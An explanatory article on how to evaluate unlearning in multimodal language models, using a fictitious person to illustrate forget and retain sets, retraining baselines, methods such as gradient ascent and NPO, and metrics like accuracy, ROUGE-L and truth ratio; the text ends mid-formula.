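# Evaluating multimodal unlearning: forgetting, retained utility, robustness and cost

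## What multimodal unlearning is and what its evaluation measures

Multimodal unlearning means changing a trained model that handles more than one kind of input, most often images and text, to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. The knowledge may concern a private person, a copyrighted character or a dangerous procedure. Evaluation tests whether that knowledge is gone, what else the model lost, whether the removed knowledge can be recovered, and what resources the removal required.

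Henrik Salo is a fictitious man with a computer-generated portrait. His profile says that he was born in 1971, lives in Tampere, tunes pianos and keeps bees. A developer trains a model on the portrait and profile until it can answer from the face that he lives in Tampere. The developer then has to make the model forget him. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for the field that this example follows. Its benchmark contains 500 fictitious people with synthetic faces and profiles written by GPT-4o. Because these people exist only in the benchmark, anything a model gets right about them, apart from lucky guesses, comes from the benchmark's data.

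Real deletion demands have several origins. European and Californian privacy law recognise a right to be forgotten, which Liu and colleagues read as requiring developers to remove specific data from a model on request. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, add copyright and licensing disputes, among them lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta, and the wish to rid models of harmful knowledge. These demands differ in how much they settle in advance. A deletion request names a person, and in principle somebody can list the training examples that concern him. A demand to remove knowledge of bomb-making comes with no such list, and someone has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. (Yoon and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified dataset, a stricter usage than much of the field's.)

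A developer could retrain the model from scratch without Salo's data, but Chen, He and colleagues (2026) write in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* that modern models, with their billions of parameters, take too much data and computation to train for this to be feasible. Requests also arrive one after another, so a developer who retrained for Salo this week might have to retrain for someone else the next. Retraining also requires finding every trace of Salo in the training data, which Liu and colleagues consider impractical.

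### How a picture and a name lead to the same fact

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures. The image encoder turns a picture into a series of numerical vectors. A connector, which many papers call an adapter, projects these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes them together with the user's question to produce an answer. Some models are designed differently. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) describes "native" models, which learn from images and text together from the beginning.

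A user can therefore find out Salo's home town by showing the portrait and asking where this man lives, by typing "Where does Henrik Salo live?" without a picture, or by giving both the portrait and the name. Researchers use the term VQA (visual question answering) for questions asked with an image, and QA for the same questions asked in text alone, with the person named.

To answer a question from the portrait alone, the model must recognise the face as Salo's and then recall the fact about him. Venhoff and colleagues call these steps hops. Naming Salo in the question removes the recognition step. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the two steps in four recent models, using 1,257 questions that refer to a person, place or thing only through its picture. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the pictured entity for another, and the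 models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly once given the name. In most of these cases, then, the model knew the fact but misidentified the picture. An unlearned model could end up in the same state, answering wrongly when shown Salo's portrait because it no longer recognises his face, but still giving his address when asked about him by name.

The two routes can also run through different parts of the network. When a question contains a name, the early layers of the language model process the name and retrieve facts that go with it. Venhoff and colleagues found that in three models of the LLaVA family, the identity of a pictured thing becomes clear only in the middle-to-late layers, after the layers that would have retrieved the facts. By contrast, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same early layers for pictures and names. This difference matters for the benchmarks because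 LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the three LLaVA models, is also one of the two models on which Liu and colleagues tested unlearning. In a model of that kind, an edit that cuts the route from the portrait could easily leave the route from the name intact. Cross-modal leakage occurs when knowledge blocked through one kind of input is still available through another.

### The data and the models in an evaluation

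Evaluators first divide the training data into a forget set of examples the model must unlearn and a retain set of examples it must still know afterwards. Salo's portrait, his profile, and the questions and answers about him belong to the forget set. In Liu and colleagues' smallest setting, the forget set covers 25 of the 500 people (5%) and the retain set covers the other 475. A held-out split covers the same 25 people with examples that were not used in unlearning, such as Salo's face from another angle or a reworded question about his job. This split is needed to tell whether the model has forgotten a fact or only one wording of it.

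The developer must also choose what kind of input to use for unlearning. Liu and colleagues tried both image-with-text and text-only versions of the forget set. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) follows other work in updating the model on image questions alone, which leaves open how unlearning affects its answers to text-only questions.

The evaluation involves three models. The original model was trained on data about all 500 people. The chosen method turns it into the unlearned model. The retain-only reference went through the same training without the forget set, so its answers about Salo show how a model responds when it has not been trained on data about him.

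This reference is practical to build when the people are fictitious. Researchers add their profiles to an existing model through a short round of further training, or fine-tuning (three passes over the data in Liu and colleagues' benchmark), and can repeat that round without the 25 profiles. For a real person whose data is scattered through a web-scale training corpus, building the reference would require the full retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

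### The ideal, and what methods optimise instead

Ideally, the unlearned model behaves like one that someone retrained without Salo. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey of the field, put this formally. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full training data, $D_f$ the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set and $U$ the unlearning procedure, and let $M_o = A(D)$ be the original model. The requirement is

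$$P_r(A(D_r)) \approx P_u(U(M_o, D, D_f)).$$

Both sides are probability distributions, because training and unlearning involve chance and two runs on the same data give slightly different models. To say how close is close enough, Sarwar and colleagues borrow a criterion from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data may affect a result. Write $M_r$ for the retrained model and $M_u$ for the unlearned one. For every event $R$, for instance "the model answers Tampere",

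$$P[M_r \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M_u \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a tight match, and zero for both means an exact one.

Suppose the retain-only reference answers "Tampere" 5% of the time, by luck. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the unlearned model must give that answer between about 3.6% and 6.5% of the time. A model that never answers "Tampere" falls below this range and has over-forgotten, because it scores lower on the target than a model that never learned it. Avoiding the answer may also be a sign that Salo was once in the data.

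Yoon and colleagues note that an exact match is rarely attainable for large models. Most methods minimise something simpler, which Sarwar and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; F_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda F_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss falls as the model's hold on the Salo answers weakens. The retain loss rises as the model gets worse on everybody else, and $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between them. Imagine a change to the weights that lowers the forget loss by 2 and raises the retain loss by 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$ the total falls by 1.5, so the change is an improvement. With $\lambda = 5$ the total rises by 0.5, and the same change counts as damage.

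This objective does not include the retain-only reference, the model trained without Salo's data. A method can therefore reach a very low total loss and still produce a model that differs greatly from that reference, so a low loss cannot replace an evaluation.

### The methods that recur

Eight methods appear repeatedly in comparisons, and Chen and colleagues define all of them. In terms of the example, the methods work as follows.

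- Gradient ascent (GA) runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, making the correct answers about Salo less likely. Nothing in it protects other knowledge.
- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Papers abbreviate it GD, GADiff or GradDiff.
- KL minimization also makes the Salo answers less likely, and it penalises the model when its word-by-word predictions on the retain set drift from those of the original model. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
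- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the Salo answers as ones to disfavour relative to a comparison model. It is a form of gradient ascent whose push weakens once an answer has become unlikely.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal states. It pushes the states that forget examples produce at a chosen layer towards a random vector, and holds the states for retain examples near their original values.
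- Refusal training, which Chen and colleagues list as IdkNLL, replaces the answers about Salo with "I do not know" and trains the model on these together with the unchanged retain set.
- MANU, from *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), ranks neurons in the vision and language parts by how much more they matter to the forget set than to the retain set. It then sets the contribution of the highest-ranked ones to zero.
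- MIP-Editor looks for paths, chains of neurons running from layer to layer, that carry the target information for text and for image-with-text input. It blocks those paths and then retrains only the neurons on them, with a loss like RMU's, to repair what the retain set needs.

GA lowers the logarithm of the answer's probability with the same weight whether that probability is one half or one in a million, and since the logarithm has no lower bound, GA has no natural stopping point. In the loss that Chen and colleagues give for NPO, this weight is multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the answer's probability falls relative to the comparison model. With NPO's strength parameter $\beta$ set to 1, the factor is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and about 0.02 once "Tampere" has become a hundred times less likely.

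The same name can refer to different methods in different papers. Chen and colleagues use the frozen original model as the comparison model in NPO, and also describe a variant that adds a retain loss. Liu and colleagues describe NPO with a comparison model fine-tuned only on the retain set.

### The four dimensions

Sarwar and colleagues sort the measures of success under forgetting, utility retention, robustness and efficiency.

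To measure forgetting, an evaluator shows the unlearned model Salo's portrait and asks where he lives, then asks the same question using his name instead of the portrait, and compares the answers with those of the retain-only reference. The simplest measure is accuracy on such questions. Other measures use the probability the model assigns to the right answer, even when it gives a different one.

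Utility retention is how well the model keeps the knowledge and abilities that unlearning was not meant to remove. Liu and colleagues test whether the model still knows the jobs of the 475 people in the retain set. They also ask about 153 real celebrities who were not part of the unlearning, to see whether deleting invented people has damaged knowledge of real ones. They add general tests of reasoning and helpfulness, because a model that forgets the right people but can no longer discuss a photograph of a street is of little use.

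To test robustness, the evaluator checks whether the model has lost its knowledge of Salo or whether the original test just fails to elicit it. Chen and colleagues try many ways to recover that knowledge. They replace the original image with another that has the same relevant content, and they hide the request in an image of typed text. They also alter the model through quantization and relearning. Quantization, ordinarily used to save memory, stores weights at lower numerical precision. Relearning trains the model briefly on related data to see whether the lost knowledge returns faster than the retain-only reference can acquire it.

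Efficiency measures the resources that unlearning uses. Sarwar and colleagues list running time, peak memory, number of arithmetic operations and energy use. The natural comparison is with retraining, since a method that uses nearly as many resources loses its main advantage.

Papers differ in which tests they assign to each of these dimensions. Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs or gradients whether an example, such as Salo's profile, was in its training data. Sarwar and colleagues group it with the privacy checks that accompany forgetting, whereas Chen and colleagues count it towards robustness. Liu and colleagues treat a text-only question about Salo as part of the ordinary measurement of forgetting in their benchmark, but Chen and colleagues classify it as an attack on the model's input. Two robustness scores may therefore be based on different tests, so a reader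 who wants to compare them has to check which tests each one includes.

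## Setting up a fair test

An evaluator has to decide how to interpret a score before measuring it. Suppose an unlearned model answers 10% of the questions about Henrik Salo correctly. If the original model answered only 12% correctly, unlearning removed almost nothing. If a model that was never trained on his profile would get 25% by guessing, the method has over-forgotten. If the questions came with the same portrait that the developer used for unlearning, the score might rise to 40% with a new photograph.

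### Matching a retrained model or withholding answers

Yoon and colleagues, writing about language models in general, reserve the term "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model. They class GA and NPO as suppression, methods like RMU as obfuscation, and training a model to reply "I do not know" as refusal. They also separate unlearning from knowledge editing, which replaces one fact with another, and from filters around a model, which leave its weights unchanged. By this definition, most of the methods that multimodal papers compare aim at something other than unlearning, although any of them might still produce a model close to the retrained one.

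The choice of aim can reverse the ranking of two unlearned models. For example, a test might have 100 four-option questions about Salo, of which the retain-only reference gets 27 right, mostly by luck. One unlearned model refuses every question and scores 0, while another answers them all and scores 29. The refusing model ranks higher if the aim is to withhold answers. If the aim is to match a model that never learned about Salo, the second model ranks higher because its score is 2 points from the reference, compared with 27 for the refusing model.

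People can also disagree about what a model should forget when information has more than one source. A local newspaper's page about piano tuners in Tampere might remain in the training data after Salo's profile is removed. The retrained model could then still say where he works, and Yoon and colleagues would accept the same answer from an unlearned model, though Salo might not. The retraining standard can also require more than refusing to answer. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the model later refused those particular problems, it would still keep the general gain in mathematical ability. Their definition requires removing that gain too, to the extent that the retrained model lacks it.

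Yoon and colleagues themselves make a good case for the looser usage. In many products the harm comes from exposing information, so a system that reliably withholds Salo's address does what he needs. A rule against revealing addresses also works without access to the training data. Full retraining is often impractical, and even when it is feasible, the retrained model can behave badly, for instance by inventing a plausible home town for Salo when a refusal would serve him better.

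Yoon and colleagues accept that all of these aims are useful. They reply that an easier test does not become evidence for the same claim just because another test is difficult, and that withheld answers often return when somebody rewords the question or fine-tunes the model a little. They are willing to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" come with a stated guarantee and a matching baseline. An evaluator can therefore set aside most of the dispute over the word and check that a paper states its aim and uses a baseline that fits it.

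Multimodal papers often lack a comparison with a retrained model. In their main results, Liu and colleagues compare each method with the original model but not with a retrained one. *PRMU* (2026), a newer benchmark for forgetting people, states that its scores mainly measure suppression. Work on text-only models has the same weakness. TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, compares the unlearned model's answer probabilities with those of a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues point to later papers that used TOFU without the retrained model. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, has no well-defined set of training examples to delete, so a lower score can only show suppression.

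When full retraining isn't feasible, Yoon and colleagues recommend using the strongest available substitute and stating what it approximates. The developer can repeat only the fine-tuning stage, leaving out the forget set, retrain a smaller model, or use a checkpoint saved before training on the forget data. Repeating the fine-tuning is enough for Salo because his data entered the model only at that stage.

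### Checking that the model knew the target

Researchers who work with invented people first have to teach the model about them. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* that this step often fails, which they call "stage 1 failure". After fine-tuning on either of two benchmarks, MLLMU-Bench and FIUBench (another collection of invented faces with private details), the models reproduced few of the names, jobs and other specifics that unlearning would later have to remove.

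In Liu and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly filled in 25.81% of the blanks in sentences about people in the smallest forget set before any unlearning, and 17.19% after GA. The model therefore got about 74 of every 100 blanks wrong from the start, and GA added roughly 9 more. A reader who saw only the final score could attribute all 83 errors to GA.

Kwon and colleagues also examined what the models had stored. They gave each model a portrait and the words "The name of the person in the image is", then measured its confidence in the right name. On a scale where 100 would mean certainty, average confidence was 4.25 for FIUBench and 9.76 for MLLMU-Bench. They also corrupted the part of the question that refers to the person, restored the model's internal states layer by layer, and recorded which layers brought the right answer back. Distinct layers did so for 20 public figures, but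 the effect was negligible or scattered for the invented people. The comparison somewhat favours the public figures, since Kwon and colleagues first confirmed that the base model already had information about them. It still supports their main point, that fine-tuning had not stored the invented people in the way the model stores people it already has information about.

They trace the failure to too little repetition and to the kind of question used in training. In a trial with a single invented person, recall improved as the number of training questions rose from 20 towards 200, although the model's uncertainty jumped at 180, which they interpret as overfitting. A question that shows only a face needs both recognition and recall, and models learn this combination poorly without practice on recall alone. Recall was best when 70% of the training questions supplied the name along with the picture.

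Their benchmark, ReMem, applies both lessons. It has 20 invented people, each with 100 question-answer pairs in that 70:30 mix and images that vary in pose, clothing and background. After fine-tuning on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 91.50% of the key facts exactly, up from 13.33%. It gave 81.33% when both the images and the question forms were new.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on MLLMU-Bench and ReMem in *AIM*, a paper that proposes an unlearning method. With a 5% forget set and before any unlearning, the model chose the right option for 39.2% of the forget questions in MLLMU-Bench and produced the exact fact for 93.3% of those in ReMem, even though choosing an option is normally easier. The low MLLMU-Bench score is partly due to the model, because the newer Qwen3-VL-8B reached 68.0% on the same questions.

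ReMem then scores unlearning along three axes. The forget axis counts how often the model still states the exact fact when asked in the familiar way. The test axis counts the same thing with new images and new question forms. The exposure axis concerns what the model favours internally, whether or not it says it. For Salo's job, the evaluator collects every job that occurs in the dataset, has the model assign a probability to each as the ending of "The job of the person in the image is", and finds the rank of the true one. With $|A|$ candidate jobs,

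$$\text{Exposure} = \frac{|A| - \text{rank}}{|A| - 1} \times 100.$$

If there are 21 candidates, "piano tuner" scores 100 in first place, 50 in eleventh and 0 in last.

Kwon and colleagues treat lower exposure as always better, which conflicts with the retraining standard. A model never trained on Salo would not systematically rank his true job last. If it ranked the jobs without regard to who was in the picture, the right answers would fall in the middle on average and score about 50. NPO left the 7-billion-parameter model with an exposure of 52.15 on questions that supplied the name. They take this high figure as a warning that NPO may only have masked the knowledge, but it is close to what a model without that knowledge would score.

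A method that Lee and colleagues propose shows masking more clearly. With a 10% forget set, exact answers fell from 91.7% to 38.3%, but exposure fell only from 69.1 to 63.9. The model had stopped stating many of the facts but still ranked them well above the middle of the ranking. These results call for caution because a 10% forget set in ReMem contains only two people, and a 5% set contains one.

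### Invented people or real knowledge

MLLMU-Bench divides its material into four sets, and many later evaluations follow this design or adapt it.

| Set | Contents | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | 25, 50 or 75 of the 500 invented people | Scores fall |
| Test | The same people in new poses, with reworded or new questions | Scores fall here too |
| Retain | The remaining invented people | Scores hold |
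| Real celebrity | 153 public figures who play no part in unlearning | Scores hold |

Each person has 14 questions, half asked with the picture and half in text alone. The questions are multiple choice, free response or fill-in-the-blank. Liu and colleagues built the test set by using an image generator to redraw each forget-set face from other angles. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) still uses the forget, test and retain sets to evaluate a new method. *PRMU* instead uses one control group of people related to the target and another of unrelated subjects. If Salo were a target, a second piano tuner in Tampere would be a stricter check for collateral damage than a person drawn at random.

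A retain-only reference takes little compute to train when the people in the data are invented, but real deletion requests will often concern something the model learned during its original training. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) name three pitfalls in existing benchmarks: testing methods on the examples they were trained on, relying on knowledge recently added by fine-tuning, and giving every method the same training settings. They designed their benchmark, GEMMU, to avoid all three.

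GEMMU uses 139 real concepts that the models already know, including people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. It also includes 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks, which the researchers teach to the models by fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues applied NPO with identical settings to real and invented faces, and to real and invented landmarks. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first epoch (one pass over the training data), while the pre-trained knowledge declined much more slowly. The average difference across eight methods was in the same direction but smaller, because some methods barely forgot anything and others made the model collapse.

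Chew and colleagues attribute this to how the models acquired the knowledge. Many unlearning methods amount to fine-tuning in reverse, and a recent, isolated addition is easier to reverse than knowledge connected to much else. They also prove, under strong assumptions, that removing pre-trained knowledge must damage some of the knowledge meant to be kept. The work on ReMem suggests another possible reason. If the models had only half learned the invented people and landmarks, the curves would fall quickly for that reason alone. Chew and colleagues plot scores relative to their starting values, so the plots don't show how well the models knew the material at the outset. On ReMem, where models had memorised the invented facts well, five methods still left between 22% and 42% of exact answers in place after five epochs on questions that supplied the name. The two studies used different models,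 settings and questions, so their results can't be compared directly, but an evaluator who uses invented people should make sure the model has learned them thoroughly before drawing conclusions from how fast it forgets them.

Tests that use real concepts still need that check. Before unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B had 74.86% accuracy on GEMMU's multiple-choice questions about pictured forget concepts. When it had to write its own answers about pictured concepts, it scored only 15.77 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in order, so unlearning could not lower that score by much.

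When the knowledge to be forgotten comes from pre-training, the evaluator also has no reference model trained only on the retained data. Chew and colleagues compare each unlearned model with the model before unlearning, which measures how far a method suppresses real knowledge but not how closely it matches retraining. Using invented people allows a comparison with retraining but may make removal look too easy. To claim both that a method approximates retraining and that it works on realistic targets, an evaluator needs both kinds of data.

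### Keeping some examples back

Held-out examples matter because a model trained to forget Salo using five photographs can learn to fail on only those five. Chew and colleagues checked eight earlier benchmarks and found that five scored methods on the same examples used for unlearning, while three only partly separated the test examples from the training ones. MLLMU-Bench is one of these three because it has held-out examples for the people the model should forget but none for the people it should retain.

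GEMMU splits each concept's examples into 5 for training and 10 for testing, in both the forget set and the retain set. The test examples use different images of the same concept and reworded questions. In multiple-choice questions, the wrong options and their order may also change.

Some targets in text-only unlearning need this less. If the aim is to stop a model from producing one particular password, a test on that string covers most of what matters. But no fixed string or array of pixels corresponds to Tokyo Tower, which can appear by day or night, from different angles and distances, and in photographs or drawings. Chew and colleagues ran unlearning with image questions and with text questions, using the same dataset and settings, and found a much larger gap between training and test scores with images.

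Scores on the training examples can overstate how much a model has forgotten and hide damage to the knowledge it should retain. Suppose a model scores 75% on every set of examples before unlearning. Afterward, it scores 10% on the forget photographs it trained on and 45% on new ones. It scores 80% on the retain examples it trained on and 62% on new ones. On the training examples, the method seems to have lowered accuracy on the target knowledge by 65 points and raised accuracy on the rest by 5. On new examples, it lowered them by 30 and 13 points.

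ReMem reports an example of the first half of this. When questions supplied the name, the 7-billion-parameter model still gave 21.79% of the exact facts after NPO on familiar questions, and 32.14% when the images and wording were new. When questions left the name out, the figures were 20.83% and 21.43%, so the size of the gap depends on whether the question supplies the name.

The effect of unlearning on held-out questions should be measured from the original model's score on those same questions. In Liu and colleagues' smallest setting, the original LLaVA model chose correctly on 51.70% of the forget questions and 47.86% of the altered ones, which were harder even before unlearning because their poses and wording were unfamiliar. GA lowered accuracy on the altered questions to 38.40%, a fall of 9.5 points from 47.86%. Subtracting from 51.70% would give 13.3 points and count the extra difficulty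 of the altered questions as forgetting.

Even with this kind of split, a method that trains on the retain set can learn the answers to the retain test, because GEMMU's training and test questions ask about the same facts with different pictures and wording. Gradient difference trains on the retain set, and LLaVA-1.5-7B afterwards correctly filled in 87.52% of the blanks in text questions about retained concepts, up from 65.79% before unlearning. A score above the original model's shows that the method taught the model something, but it is weak evidence about facts that the retain questions don't cover. To test those, the evaluator needs material that no method trains on, such as Liu and colleagues' celebrities.

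### Tuning each method separately

Most of the benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed gave every method the same settings, which can decide the result in advance. When Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL minimization on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the winner depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. They scored each method by its average on held-out retain questions minus its average on held-out forget questions. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU won clearly and KL minimization appeared to do nothing. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL minimization won by a wide margin.

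The best learning rate can differ greatly between methods. Chew and colleagues searched for the best setting of each method on LLaVA-1.5-7B and chose $10^{-6}$ for GA and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for refusal training, a factor of 200. They also tried refusal training at four learning rates to remove knowledge of fruits from Qwen3-VL-8B. At the three lower rates, fill-in-the-blank accuracy on pictured fruits had barely changed after eight epochs.

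This casts doubt on some comparisons made with shared or borrowed settings. Kwon and colleagues used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for all five methods and both sizes of LLaVA. On questions that supplied the name, NPO left 36.07% of exact answers in the 13-billion-parameter model and 21.79% in the smaller one. They conclude that larger models store facts with more redundancy, but the larger model may just have needed a higher learning rate. Lee and colleagues used training schedules from earlier work for the methods they compared with their own, then cut GA and NPO to a single epoch because both collapsed quickly. With 10% of MLLMU-Bench to forget, the two methods still left LLaVA-1.5-7B with a score of zero on every measure, including questions about retained people and celebrities. That result shows the effect of overly aggressive training, not whether NPO with gentler settings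 would have performed worse than the new method.

For their own search, Chew and colleagues tried several settings per method and kept the one with the highest value of

$$\text{mean retain score} - \text{mean forget score},$$

calculated on training examples only, so that the test examples could not influence the choice. The formula treats a point of retention as worth exactly a point of forgetting. A setting that leaves retention at 70 and the forget score at 40 gets 30, and a setting that leaves them at 50 and 10 gets 40. The second wins, though a developer who cannot afford to lose 20 points of retained knowledge would choose the first. Such a developer should fix a minimum retain score and look for the most forgetting above it.

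A hyperparameter search can be too narrow. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the search chose the highest learning rate tried for six of the eight methods that have one, so a higher rate might have worked better. The doubt is greatest for KL minimization. Its search on Qwen stopped at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictured forget concepts barely changed, from 88.82% to 88.81%. The same method needed $5 \times 10^{-5}$ on LLaVA, so its failure on Qwen may be due to the search range rather than the method. Each extra setting requires another training run, which limits how wide a search can be, so papers should report the range they searched along with the chosen setting.

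Two methods can also score differently by chance. Chew et al. and Lee et al. each used a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Without repeated runs, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better.

### A checklist before the first score

- State whether the method should match a retrained model or withhold answers, and name the baseline for that aim.
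- Measure the original model on every forget question, and report how far above guessing it starts.
- If the targets are invented, confirm that the model can recall them from new pictures and in new words.
- If the targets are real, say what stands in for the missing retain-only reference.
- Keep back unseen images and reworded questions for both the forget set and the retain set, and measure the original model on those as well.
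- Search settings for each method separately, without using the test examples, and widen the range if the best value lies at its edge.
- Fix the acceptable loss of retained knowledge in advance, and run the leading methods with more than one seed.

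## Measuring forgetting

After choosing a baseline and held-out questions, the evaluator asks the unlearned model about Henrik Salo and scores its answers. The simplest metrics count correct answers. Others compare the model's wording with a reference answer, use the probability the model assigns to that answer, or measure how far the model's probabilities are from those of the retain-only reference.

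### Multiple-choice and fill-in accuracy

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. A model that picks the right option in 8 of 20 questions about Salo has an accuracy of 40%, but some of those answers will be lucky guesses. If the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly among four options for the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

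An accuracy of 40% then means that the model can answer 4 of the 20 questions (20%) without guessing. Fill-in questions such as "Henrik Salo works as a ____" are harder to guess because the model has to produce the words itself. Their scoring also depends more on exact wording, since a script that looks for "piano tuner" will mark "piano technician" wrong.

Both kinds of accuracy can fall without any forgetting, because refusals score 0, as do replies that repeat one syllable or never name an option. Evaluators can separate these cases by counting refusals and unusable replies apart from wrong answers. Accuracy also depends only on the model's first choice. If unlearning lowers the probability of Tampere from 0.85 to 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over three other towns, the model still chooses Tampere and its accuracy doesn't change.

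### Word overlap

When the model answers in its own sentences, evaluators often compare its words with those of a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, a benchmark that gives synthetic faces to TOFU's 200 invented authors, use the recall version:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{words in the longest shared series}}{\text{words in the reference answer}}.$$

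BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at runs of neighbouring words. Let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word runs in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and let $B$ be a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. The usual version is

$$\text{BLEU} = B \, (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Suppose the reference answer is "Henrik Salo lives in Tampere".

| Model's answer | ROUGE-L recall | BLEU |
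|---|---|---|
| Henrik Salo lives in Tampere | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Henrik Salo lives in Turku | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Tampere | 0.20 | 0 |
| I do not know | 0 | 0 |

The Turku answer matches 4 of 5 single words, 3 of 4 pairs, 2 of 3 triples and 1 of 2 runs of four. The fourth root of the product of these fractions is 0.67, so this wrong answer scores far above the correct one-word answer. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning*, a framework for testing unlearning in text-only models, that ROUGE has this weakness because a model can match the parts of an answer that have nothing to do with the target fact.

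Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the phrasing of a model's answers can change its ROUGE-L score substantially. On MLLMU-Bench with a 10% forget set, the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-L on the forget questions rose from 0.242 before unlearning to 0.402 after MANU. MANU only switches neurons off, so it is unlikely to have taught the model anything about the people it was supposed to forget. The increase more likely came from a change in the length or style of the answers, especially since ROUGE-L on retained people rose by a similar amount, from 0.231 to 0.430.

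### Answer probability and truth ratio

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes anything. An evaluator with access to these numbers can measure how strongly the model supports "Henrik Salo lives in Tampere" even when it writes something else. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, $P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question with its image and $y$ the answer. Because long answers would always come out less probable than short ones, Dontsov and colleagues correct for the number of tokens $|y|$:

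$$P(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

Suppose each word of the Salo answer is one token. Before unlearning, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of the first four words and 0.30 to "Tampere", so the corrected probability is $(0.95^4 \times 0.30)^{1/5} = 0.75$. If unlearning makes "Tampere" ten times less likely and doesn't change the other words, the corrected probability is still 0.48. Because it averages over the easy words at the start of the sentence, it can fall modestly even when the probability of the one word that matters falls sharply. Scoring only the tokens that carry the fact avoids this.

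Answer probability can reveal that a model is refusing to answer when low word overlap suggests that it has forgotten. SMFA (Sculpted Memory Forgetting Adapter) adds a small set of weights to a model and trains them so that the model refuses the forget questions. Chen and colleagues found that SMFA lowered ROUGE-L on those questions from 0.242 to 0.139, well below the retain-only reference's 0.207. The answer probability barely changed, from 0.499 to 0.488, while the retain-only reference had 0.254.

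A general loss of confidence, however, lowers the answer probability just as forgetting does. The truth ratio deals with this by comparing the right answer with wrong ones of the same form. With $\hat{y}$ a rewording of the right answer and $y'_1, \dots, y'_n$ the wrong answers,

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(y'_i \mid x)^{1/|y'_i|}}{P(\hat{y} \mid x)^{1/|\hat{y}|}}.$$

If "Salo's home is in Tampere" has a corrected probability of 0.5 and the versions with other towns average 0.1, then $R = 0.2$. Halving every probability leaves $R$ at 0.2. If unlearning lowers only the right answer's probability, from 0.5 to 0.1, $R$ rises to 1.

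$R = 1$ indicates ignorance only if the wrong answers are as plausible as the right one. A model that knows nothing about Salo except that he has a Finnish name might favour Helsinki over Tampere, which would push $R$ above 1. The result therefore depends on who or what wrote the wrong answers. Dontsov and colleagues compare the right answer with five altered versions. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write three wrong answers for each question and checked automatically that they were complete and distinct. They acknowledge that this check doesn't establish that the generated answers are factually what they should be.

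Papers also disagree about whether a higher truth ratio means better forgetting. Dontsov and colleagues rescale the ratio to run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more retained knowledge. Chen and colleagues report a normalised truth ratio on the forget set and treat higher values as better forgetting. Yet in their results the fine-tuned model, which saw the facts, scores 0.570, while the retain-only reference scores 0.452. These scores fit Dontsov and colleagues' interpretation, so readers should check both reference models before trusting the arrow in the column heading.

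### Distance from the retain-only reference

The metrics so far give one number per model. Another approach is to compute the truth ratio for every forget question under both the unlearned model and the retain-only reference, and then compare the two collections of ratios. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D_{\text{KS}} = \max_t \left| F_u(t) - F_r(t) \right|,$$

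where $F_u(t)$ is the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $t$, and $F_r(t)$ is the same share for the reference. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance compares the whole shape of the distributions. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $M$ is their average,

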